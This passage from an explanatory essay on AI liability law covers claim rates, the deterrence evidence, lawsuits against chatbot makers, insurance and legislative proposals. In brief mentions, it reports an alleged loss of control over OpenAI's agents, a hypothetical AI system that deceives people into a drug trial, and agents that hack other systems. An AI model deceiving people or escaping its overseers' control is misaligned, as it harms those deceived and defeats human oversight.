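*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992. About 97 per cent of the patients injured by negligence did not sue. They were more likely than people who did claim to be over 75, to have only a minor disability, and to be on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Even among patients with a serious disability, the estimated chance of a claim was only 3.8 per cent.

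Because *q* measures money, it differs from the proportion of people who sue. *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (2007), a study led by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, used the Utah and Colorado injuries to estimate that hospitals bore about 22 per cent of the cost. That is roughly ten times the proportion of injured patients who claimed. Some of the difference is probably because costly injuries are more likely to lead to claims, and because hospitals absorb part of the cost of extra treatment even when nobody sues.

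Even 22 per cent may overstate the incentive to be careful. Only 4 of the 18 claims that Studdert and colleagues matched to their records involved negligence. If a hospital has to defend a claim regardless of how well it treated the patient, it pays more but can't avoid that cost by treating patients better. A deployer's spending on safety depends on how much less it pays for claims when it does less harm.

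Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI. A patient knows that something went wrong in a hospital and can usually obtain the medical records. A job applicant has neither advantage, so without a successful group action, *q* is probably lower for hiring software than for hospitals. Even if everyone harmed sued separately over a common question, *q* would stay low, because in Rosenberg and Spier's model each of *N* plaintiffs has only a 1/(1 + *N*) chance of winning.

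### Does more liability make anything safer?

The model predicts that harm rises when *q* falls. Several US states made it possible to test this between 2003 and 2005 by capping the damages a patient could receive for losses such as pain and suffering. A cap reduces what a hospital pays when it loses a case, and it makes some claims too small to interest a lawyer.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines how often hospital patients suffered preventable injuries before and after the caps. According to a 2015 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, an earlier version compared the change in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas with the change in 26 states that did not adopt caps in that period, so that any national trend would affect both groups. Preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the five states relative to the others. The increase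 was gradual, and deaths did not noticeably rise.

That is a large effect for a system in which so few injured patients sue. Most doctors also have insurance whose price hardly depends on their own record, as Nora Engstrom pointed out in the Jotwell review. But the study used hospital billing codes to count injuries, which miss many of them, and something else may have changed in the five states at about the same time. A UCLA analysis of California's cap puts the effect at 16 per cent, citing "the best available research". That research may well be the same study, in which case the analysis adds no independent support.

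*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 other studies, most of which found no link between liability risk and the quality of care. Of 12 studies that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found a link in some of their analyses. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had combined minor legal reforms with other measures of liability, such as insurance premiums. Doctors often don't know the details of the law, so a minor reform may not change what they do even if a large one would.

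The most likely explanation seems to be that the effect is modest and many studies could not detect it, though the evidence is also consistent with no effect. Medicine may be a poor guide to AI companies anyway, because doctors see their patients and have professional reasons to be careful, while a manager deciding whether to test a ranking model may never meet the people it ranks.

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to keep them safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators ban or restrict them. They found little evidence that lawsuits had made aircraft, cars or vaccines safer. They also estimated that for each dollar a victim receives, more than a dollar goes to legal and administrative expenses, an estimate close to RAND's figures for asbestos.

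The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that year that a few inconclusive studies came nowhere near proving that liability adds nothing to safety. They also said that tort law lets injured people hold a wrongdoer to account, a benefit that a calculation of costs and accidents leaves out.

More recent work on medical devices supports the idea that lawsuits can improve safety. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that after litigation over a type of device, companies launched fewer new devices of that type, but the ones they later developed appeared to be safer.

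Polinsky and Shavell's argument is about customers, but many people harmed by AI are not customers of the company responsible. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic models of accidents and concludes that liability matters more when the victims are third parties, because no market pressure protects them. ChatGPT's users can switch to another chatbot, but job applicants don't choose the employer's software, and people in Southaven would still live beside Grok's turbines if they boycotted it.

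### Which harms does a deployer have most reason to prevent?

A company's *q* can differ from one kind of harm to another. Suppose a deployer's system causes two kinds of harm, and each follows the curve used above. The company expects to pay for 80 per cent of the first because its victims are easy to identify, but only 5 per cent of the second because its victims don't know about it. The first dollar of safety spending prevents about $10 of harm in either case, but it saves the company about $8 if spent on the first harm and about 50 cents if spent on the second.

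The company would therefore spend $20.8 million to reduce the visible harm from $100 million to $12.5 million, and nothing to reduce the hidden harm, though it might look careful to outsiders.

No one has measured *q* for these harms, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the cases so far.

| Harm | Do victims usually know? | Is one claim worth a lawyer's time? | Share of harm the company can expect to pay for |
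|---|---|---|---|
| Death after long conversations with a chatbot | The family knows of the loss, but not always of the chatbot's part in it | Yes | Substantial if the family can prove causation |
| Unlawful face scans in Illinois | Often not | Only because the law fixes a sum | Possibly more than the harm |
| Noise from a data centre's turbines | Yes | Rarely | Moderate if the neighbours can sue together |
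| Unfair ranking by hiring software | Rarely | Rarely | Small unless a court certifies a class |
| Overcharging by a personalised pricing model | Almost never | No | Close to nothing |

Some safety work reduces several harms at once. A good system for logging and testing a chatbot's answers may catch both dangerous replies to a suicidal user and bad financial advice. But if the company has to choose what to test for first, liability encourages it to choose harms over which a named plaintiff could sue.

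### Have AI companies changed their products after being sued?

The changes to chatbots broadly fit this prediction. The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. That day the company said it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

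Character Technologies announced new protections for minors when Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. A year later, after more families had sued, it said that by 25 November 2025 it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a bigger concession than parental controls because it removed the app's main feature for all minors, although the company said they made up less than a tenth of its users.

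Both companies acted before any jury had reached a verdict. If the suits prompted them, they were responding to the damages they might owe and to the publicity.

The effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of other events in those months. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI wanted for its corporate restructuring, wrote to the company about the deaths. California passed its law on companion chatbots in October, and two US senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors the day before Character Technologies announced its own restriction.

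Meta's behaviour suggests that publicity alone can lead a company to add safeguards. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after a Reuters investigation revealed internal rules that had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. But Meta agreed to the much stricter limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram only when it settled with the states.

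Facebook's face recognition is a better test because the harm was diffuse and no children died. The $650 million settlement required changes only for class members in Illinois. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved it, Facebook shut down the system worldwide and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and regulatory uncertainty, and it was also under pressure over leaked internal documents, but a law that let individuals sue had made keeping the data very expensive. A company can change its behavior in response to a diffuse harm if the law raises *q* enough.

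By contrast, SafeRent restricted its scoring of tenants with housing vouchers under a settlement reached more than two years after the renters sued. The delay may reflect low *q*, but tenant screening also attracts far less press coverage than a child's death. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference in speed came from liability.

### Could liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

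Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability may discourage the companies building the most advanced AI from investigating and disclosing its risks. Plaintiffs can later use a test report to prove that the company knew of a danger, as they used internal documents against the asbestos and tobacco companies. Ramakrishnan calls this effect "actively perverse", because society depends largely on these companies to discover the risks.

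In an invented example, a hidden fault in a company's software will cause $50 million of harm. If the company doesn't look for the fault, victims will struggle to prove anything, and the company expects to pay for 10 per cent of the harm, or $5 million. It could find the fault for $1 million and partly fix it for $2 million, which would reduce the harm to $20 million. But the remaining victims could use its test report as evidence, so it would expect to pay for 40 per cent of that harm, or $8 million. Finding and partly fixing the fault would therefore cost the company $11 million instead of $5 million, even though spending $3 million would prevent $30 million of harm.

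The incentive would reverse if the company could fix the fault completely, or if a court accepted the partial fix as reasonable care. The problem is worst for risks that companies can detect but don't yet know how to remove, and much of the work on advanced AI involves such risks. The problem may also affect what companies tell the public. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason.

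Negligence law can penalise a company for failing to test. The Fifth Circuit expected asbestos makers to test their products. But a claimant usually has to show what a proper test would have found, and that is difficult if nobody ran one. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability but doesn't think any change to tort law would solve this problem. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to investigate the risks.

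### What if the company couldn't pay, or has insurance?

A judgment-proof company can ignore any harm beyond what it owns. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk for $20 million a year would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the firm only $5 million. The firm would not buy the measure, even if courts worked perfectly.

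Compulsory insurance could change that decision. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If it could see that the measure worked, it could cut the premium by $50 million, and the firm would gain from buying the measure. Lawmakers would have to require the insurance, because a firm has no reason to pay for cover against losses it could escape through bankruptcy.

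There is some evidence that requiring companies to carry insurance or a similar guarantee reduces harm. Trout cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower on oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state introduced such a requirement, small producers did considerably less environmental damage, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring and pricing outweigh this effect. They may not if insurers compete by charging too little or accept superficial compliance in place of real precautions. He thinks the benefit would be greatest for rare disasters that hurt people other than a company's customers. He proposes a narrow requirement for advanced AI developers to insure against such disasters,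 preferably through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, but it did not fund the research.

Some insurers have instead been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general business liability policies for injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some of its professional and management policies.

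A large deployer without insurance cover would have to pay claims itself, which should make it more careful. For a small deployer, an exclusion may leave nobody worth suing, because the insurer was the only party with enough money to pay.

Lawyers already avoid defendants without money. Shishene Jing, who formerly investigated AI companies for the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in 2026 that a copyright suit over AI training costs about as much to bring against a four-person start-up as against a $100 billion company. Almost all the defendants in the published list of such suits are well funded. Jing also cites research finding that a large increase in a company's cash roughly doubled its chance of being sued by firms that buy patents to sue over them.

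A small company can still harm many people if it sells software. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes start-ups that give automated legal advice to thousands of people who can't afford a lawyer. If the advice is wrong in the same way for everyone, the losses could far exceed the start-up's assets. The users are also badly placed to sue, because they can't afford legal help. The paper proposes liability insurance whose price depends on how well the service performs.

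### Can reputation and regulation fill the gap?

Besides avoiding lawsuits, companies spend money on safety to keep customers and staff, satisfy regulators and avoid bad publicity, and because many of their employees don't want to hurt anyone. In the model, these motives have the same effect as a higher *q*. A company that expects only to pay damages for 5 per cent of the harm it does will spend nothing on safety. If it also expects to lose customers and pay fines worth another 15 per cent of the harm, it will spend $6.9 million.

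However, the pressure from reputation is weakest in many of the same cases as the pressure from liability. A newspaper is much more likely to report the death of a named teenager than a two-point fall in older applicants' chances of getting a job. Customers can't punish a company for a harm that nobody has noticed, and an employer might be happy with a program that rejects qualified people as long as it fills the vacancy.

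Regulators can do more about hidden harm if they inspect companies without waiting for complaints. US banks have to test their lending for discrimination partly because examiners check it. Few rejected borrowers would discover discrimination on their own. Hiring software has no similar federal inspector. So a deployer's spending on hidden harms depends heavily on whether outsiders can measure them.

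### Can liability prevent useful products?

More liability isn't always better, because a company may withdraw a product instead of making it safer. This happened with polymers for medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but defending them was expensive, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

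*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the polymer suppliers' liability risk rose. Patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while patenting of the polymers didn't noticeably change. The suppliers had other customers and lost little by leaving the implant market. A developer of a general-purpose AI model might likewise refuse to serve hospitals or crisis lines if they brought in a small part of its revenue but most of its legal risk.

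Liability can lead to more deaths if it makes products that protect people more expensive. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) examined accidental deaths, other than those on the roads, in US states between 1981 and 2000. They associated the period's limits on liability with an estimated 24,000 fewer deaths. They argue that lower legal costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people bought more of them. They linked caps on damages for pain and suffering, among other reforms, to fewer deaths, while Zabinski and Black linked such caps to more injuries in hospitals. Both findings could be true, since one concerns many kinds of accidents and the other concerns hospital care. But states that limit liability may differ from other states in ways that also affect accidents, so the figure of 24,000 is far from certain.

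A chatbot developer could make a similar argument. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 suicidal people to seek help and contributes to the deaths of two others. The developer may have to pay for the two deaths, but it can't charge for most of the value of the lives it helped save. If it had to pay for every death, it might stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, and more people might die.

The argument is much weaker for a hidden harm that costs little to prevent. An employer that had to pay for biased rankings could test the software, choose another vendor or go back to reading applications. The motel in Chicago could have paid $500 for treatment.

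## Which legal changes would narrow the gap, and what would they cost?

Employers could often test their hiring software cheaply, but they have little reason to while so few rejected applicants can sue. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed many ways to change this. Most of the proposals would help people who already know about a harm to prove a claim, win it or collect the money. Few would help people notice a harm, although failing to notice is probably what stops most victims of diffuse harm from seeking a remedy.

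### Should a developer pay even if it was careful?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be strictly liable, because it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Weil also argues that negligence law encourages companies to take only well-established precautions, while strict liability would give them a reason to invent new ones.

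Strict liability can't deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Weil would therefore add punitive damages after a near miss. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

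The award would be 200 times the compensation. At the nine-to-one ratio that the Supreme Court treats as a rough upper limit, punitive damages would be $90 million, less than 5 per cent of what Weil's method requires. He accepts that courts resist high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. States could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but they can't change the limit on the ratio, which is constitutional. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk, since a 0.02 per cent risk would justify only $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates and have to make them earlier, with less evidence. He also concedes that the method fails if a catastrophe happens without an earlier near miss.

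Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, thinks strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. According to the abstract of his *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. A developer's liability insurance would cover the same injuries again, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

Suppose an AI product injures ten customers a year, and their health insurers pay $100,000 in bills for each injury. Strict liability leads the developer to prevent two of the injuries, which saves $200,000. The developer buys insurance against the other eight claims. If its insurer charges $1.50 for every dollar it pays out, the insurance costs $1.2 million. Customers pay that through the product's price and get $800,000 back, so they lose $400,000 on the insurance to gain $200,000 in safety.

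The result depends on how much safer the product becomes and how expensive the insurance is. US health insurers can sometimes reclaim their costs from a patient's damages, which reduces the duplication. Geistfeld's argument hardly applies to a job applicant, because nobody sells insurance against an unfair ranking.

### What would the AI LEAD Act do?

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would let people sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. It classifies those systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, at least for claims under the Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists 12 endorsers, including parents' groups, the main association of plaintiffs' lawyers and one AI company,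 Bria AI, but none of the largest developers.

The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), would help claimants at several steps:

- They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause.
- A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of what exactly went wrong.
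- Individuals, classes and state attorneys general could all sue, and could recover legal costs.
- Terms of service could not waive a claimant's rights or rule out a "forum or procedure".

The AI LEAD Act's ban on such terms may not end compulsory arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the relevant statute mentioned class actions and barred consumers from waiving their rights. Congress avoided this problem by expressly naming arbitration in its 2022 law restricting arbitration of sexual harassment claims. The AI LEAD Act would be more likely to end compulsory arbitration if it did the same.

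The bill would help the families of people who died after using a chatbot much more than it would help job applicants. It would cover hiring software, because its definition of an AI system includes tools that only assist with decisions, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). But an applicant would still have to show that a defect more likely than not caused the rejection, and the bill doesn't set a minimum award. A court would also have to dismiss the claim against an employer that used the software as intended, if the developer was in the case and could pay. Existing discrimination law would still give the employer a reason to test the software, but the bill would add little to that reason.

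The AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that happened before it passed, if the suit was filed afterwards. Companies would probably challenge this as a denial of due process. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced.

### How large should a fixed award be?

Fixed statutory damages have the best record of getting money to people with small losses. Privacy campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers favour them, while business groups object that total damages can far exceed the harm.

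Both sides have a point, because a uniform award per person has to be large enough to make a claim worth bringing, while the total has to match the harm. Suppose biased software ranks a million older applicants, and 1,000 of them miss out on a job because of it, losing $20,000 each. The total harm is $20 million. Awarding each of the million applicants $500 would cost the vendor $500 million, or 25 times the harm. Awarding each of them $20 would match the harm, but nobody would sue alone for that amount.

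Congress has sometimes dealt with this by capping damages in class actions. A person harassed by a debt collector can recover up to $1,000 in statutory damages, but in a class action the other members together can't recover more than $500,000 or 1 per cent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. The cap protects small companies from ruin but does little to deter large ones, since $500,000 divided among a million applicants is 50 cents each. A cap tied to the vendor's revenue from the software would preserve more of the deterrent.

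Fixed awards would cost less if lawmakers limited them to breaches that are easy to avoid, such as failing to test a hiring tool or to tell applicants about it. A duty to tell applicants would also help them notice a harm, which few other changes would do.

### What if one company can't pay for the damage?

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the company showed that it could pay claims itself. This would help claimants collect what they win, and it would involve insurers, who are more cautious, before anyone got hurt.

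Insurers have been excluding AI risks from their policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build an AI insurance market. If lawmakers required developers to carry insurance before such a market existed, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could operate. The public might then be better protected but have fewer developers to choose from.

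Other developers could also cover the shortfall. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one leading developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should pay the rest. He borrows the idea from the US state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers by charging the remaining insurers.

The scheme would work mainly by giving companies a reason to watch one another. In the earlier example, a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A safety measure that halves the risk costs $20 million a year but reduces the firm's expected losses by only $5 million. Under Friedman's rule, its competitors would owe the other $9 billion, so the same measure would save them $45 million a year. They would gain by paying for it or by pressing the firm to adopt it. But if there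 are five equal competitors, each would save only $9 million, less than the measure costs, so they would have to share the cost. Friedman suggests exempting such safety agreements from antitrust law.

A firm might take more risks if its competitors had to cover its losses. Friedman's main answer is that competitors would pay only after the firm had spent everything it had, so it would be no better off than it is now. He would also charge riskier firms more, judging risk by factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Those factors reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is.

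American nuclear plants have had a similar arrangement since 1975. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, all the operators must contribute, and each could owe more than $150 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects members' plants. Friedman would predict this, though the operators also feared stricter regulation. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments.

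Weil rejects the nuclear law as a model because it limits the industry's total liability and leaves the public to bear the rest. Friedman accepts that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. The scheme would also not help people with small losses.

### Could a fund pay people without a lawsuit?

A no-fault fund pays people who meet set conditions, without requiring proof that a company was careless. The best-known American example covers vaccines. After parents sued over the whooping cough vaccine in the early 1980s, several manufacturers stopped making it. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and it opened two years later. A vaccine tax funds the program, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

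Families file claims against the government, and officials called special masters decide them. A table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If a child's injury matches the table, the special masters presume that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, the family must prove that the vaccine caused it. The programme pays reasonable legal fees even to families who lose, if they had a reasonable basis for the claim and made it in good faith.

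By 2025, about 12,000 of the roughly 25,000 claims decided had succeeded, and the programme had paid out about $5 billion, an average of roughly $400,000 per successful claim. This is far more than asbestos victims or smokers typically received. Congress intended claims to be decided within about eight months, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years.

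The vaccine compensation programme has strict limits. Congress capped awards for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and had not raised the cap by 2025, though prices had roughly tripled. For most injuries, families must file within three years of the first symptom, even if they learn only later that a vaccine might be responsible. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused autism, and the special masters rejected all six test cases for lack of evidence. COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme, which has a one-year deadline and does not pay claimants' lawyers. By mid-2024 it had received about 13,000 COVID-related claims and paid fewer than 20.

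An AI fund would work best where records identify the victims, as they did for Robodebt. It would work badly for chatbot deaths, because a table that presumed ChatGPT had caused any suicide by a heavy user would make the fund pay for many deaths the chatbot had nothing to do with, and a narrower table would exclude real victims. The vaccine tax also gives manufacturers no reason to be careful, because it doesn't depend on how safe their product is. Drug regulators check vaccines before sale, but nobody checks hiring software that way.

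A levy based on emissions could keep the incentive to pollute less. Under a 1973 law, Japan paid people with asthma and similar illnesses who had lived in badly polluted areas, without requiring them to prove whose smoke had made them ill. Factories paid most of the cost in proportion to the sulphur dioxide they emitted. The scheme covered about 100,000 people at its peak, but stopped accepting new patients in 1988 after industry argued that sulphur pollution had fallen and no longer explained new cases. A similar levy on nitrogen oxides could compensate people near data centres for illness, which the NAACP's suit against xAI can't do.

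### What happens when an investor pays for the lawsuit?

In *third-party litigation funding*, an investor pays the costs of a case in return for a share of any award or settlement. Funders say they give ordinary people the means to fight large organisations. Business groups, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that secret investors encourage weak lawsuits and may influence when claimants settle.

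The British Post Office case shows both the benefits and the drawbacks. From 1999 the Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software, which sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches repay these false shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 of them, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

A group of 555 people sued the Post Office with money from Therium, a litigation funder. The Post Office fought hard, even asking the judge to step down after he ruled against it, and settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million, or 80 per cent, which left an average of a little over £20,000 each for people who had lost homes and businesses.

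Yet without the funder there would probably have been no trial. As with Robodebt, the lawsuit mattered most because it led the government to act. The judge's findings about Horizon helped to overturn convictions, and a public inquiry followed. By mid-2025, after a television drama made the scandal famous, the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, over 80 times what the claimants kept from the settlement. Much of it went to people who never joined the lawsuit.

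Courts can limit how much funders take. In 2025 a British tribunal reserved half of a £200 million settlement with Mastercard for consumers, over the funder's objections. But if courts cut returns too far, funders will stop backing difficult cases. They already look for claims worth many times the expected costs, so they might finance a large class of job applicants but not one applicant with a $2,000 loss.

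### Will AI make suing cheaper?

AI can draft a complaint, summarise thousands of documents and explain people's rights to them. In a 2025 trial, law students using AI tools completed most of their assigned legal tasks considerably faster. These tools should help people bring claims, and perhaps also notice when they have been wronged, since they can ask a chatbot whether a rejection or a bill looks unlawful.

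But faster work doesn't always make it cheaper to win. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that the outcome of a lawsuit depends on whose case is better, so both sides may do more work. Digitization made documents easier to search but also gave lawyers far more of them. One association of defence lawyers estimated that companies hand over more than 1,000 pages for each page used at trial.

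Rosenberg and Spier's model leads to the same conclusion. If AI halves the price of legal work for everyone, each side does twice as much work for the same money, and the odds don't change because the relative price is the same. When *N* people sue separately, each wins with probability 1/(1 + *Nr*), where *r* is the claimant's cost for a given amount of work divided by the company's cost.

| What AI does to the cost of legal work | *r* | Chance of winning, 2 claimants | Chance of winning, 100 claimants |
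|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the same for both sides | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| Halves it for claimants only | 0.5 | 50% | 2% |
| Halves it for claimants, quarters it for the company | 2 | 20% | 0.5% |

David and Nora Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, expected something like the last row, because companies that face many lawsuits hold the most useful data. Most large US car insurers have valued injury claims with Colossus, a program that draws on a large database of past claims, and they reportedly settle for about 20 per cent less than before. Walmart helped develop tools that draft court papers and predict case outcomes, partly from who the claimant's lawyer is. Galanter's car manufacturers already chose which cases to settle and which to fight, and software could help them choose faster and more accurately.

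The Engstroms wrote before chatbots became good at legal work. Claimants can use the newer tools too, and an individual can now get a competent first draft for almost nothing. But a chatbot can't supply a company's private record of what it paid in earlier settlements, so that part of their argument still holds.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about legal tasks, and I know of no study that shows people winning more compensation because of AI. By the end of 2025, judges had found invented citations or other AI errors in several hundred cases, many involving people without lawyers. Rules against practising law without a licence may also keep useful tools off the market. Curl and colleagues describe Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted to train volunteers to help people answer debt collection suits. Upsolve won a court order protecting the volunteers, but an appeals court overturned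 the order.

When a harm is hidden, cheaper legal work helps only after someone has found the evidence. A lawyer using AI can analyse a million hiring decisions in an afternoon, but only if the employer hands them over. Disclosure duties would therefore make AI much more useful to claimants.

### Should safe developers get protection from lawsuits?

Some proposals would make developers harder to sue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. Developers could choose to have a private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people could not sue certified developers in tort for harm caused by customers' misuse of the models. The government would license the private bodies, which would compete with one another.

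In the simple model of safety spending, such a bargain can reduce harm. A company that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm it causes spends $6.9 million on safety, causes $50 million of harm and pays $10 million in damages. A certificate that required $16.1 million of safety work and removed all liability would save the company $0.8 million. Harm would fall to $20 million, though the remaining victims would receive nothing. A company that expects to pay for only 2 per cent of the harm would refuse the certificate, because its total costs without one are $2 million. Developers will accept a demanding certificate only if they expect substantial liability without one.

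Because developers would choose their own certifier, certifiers might also compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but nobody has tested them on AI. The protection it gives developers doesn't cover civil rights or consumer protection claims, so job applicants could still bring those. The people most likely to lose the ability to sue the developer are those attacked by someone who used a chatbot to help.

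Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would give developers broader protection, blocking many civil suits against them if they disclosed certain information about their systems, NBC News reported. Disclosure helps a doctor decide whether to rely on a diagnostic tool, but it helps an injured patient less, because the patient may then have a claim only against the doctor.

### Should federal law override the states?

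Developers usually release one model for the whole country, but 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. If states define reasonable care differently, a developer must follow the strictest rule everywhere, build several versions or leave some states. A large company can afford the lawyers for this more easily than a start-up. Many Republicans also argue that such burdens could help China overtake the United States.

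Federal *pre-emption*, in which national law overrides state law, would remove the conflict, but it would also remove remedies unless Congress replaced them. Illinois users received money over face scans because their state had tried something others had not. In reply to concerns about innovation, Weil argues that if AI benefits the public in ways developers can't charge for, the government should subsidise those benefits rather than let developers pass the cost of harm to others.

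Congress has considered both approaches without adopting either. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, although an executive order can't override them by itself. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images shared without consent.

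In 2026 the proposals multiplied:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft resembles the AI LEAD Act and expressly covers financial and reputational harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It appeared around the same time as the administration's own legislative framework, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes.
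- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told reporters that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
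- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability when AI agents hack other systems, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says developers would be liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence.
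- In October, Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.

The administration's position is hard to reconcile with broad federal pre-emption of state law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But most liability law in the United States is state law. A ban on state laws that target AI development would probably still allow ordinary negligence claims, but a broader ban could block the suits that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on.

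The entries in this table are judgements about how much each proposal would help, based on the cases so far.

| Proposal | Serious individual injury | Small or hidden loss | Data centre's neighbours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with near-miss damages | Large help if causation is clear | Little | Little | Higher prices and duplicate insurance |
| AI LEAD Act | Large help | Some, through class actions | Little | Some useful products may disappear |
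| Fixed statutory damages | Little | Large help once someone notices | Some, if the law covers pollution | Awards can far exceed the harm |
| Shared residual liability | Only after a catastrophe | None | Only after a catastrophe | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
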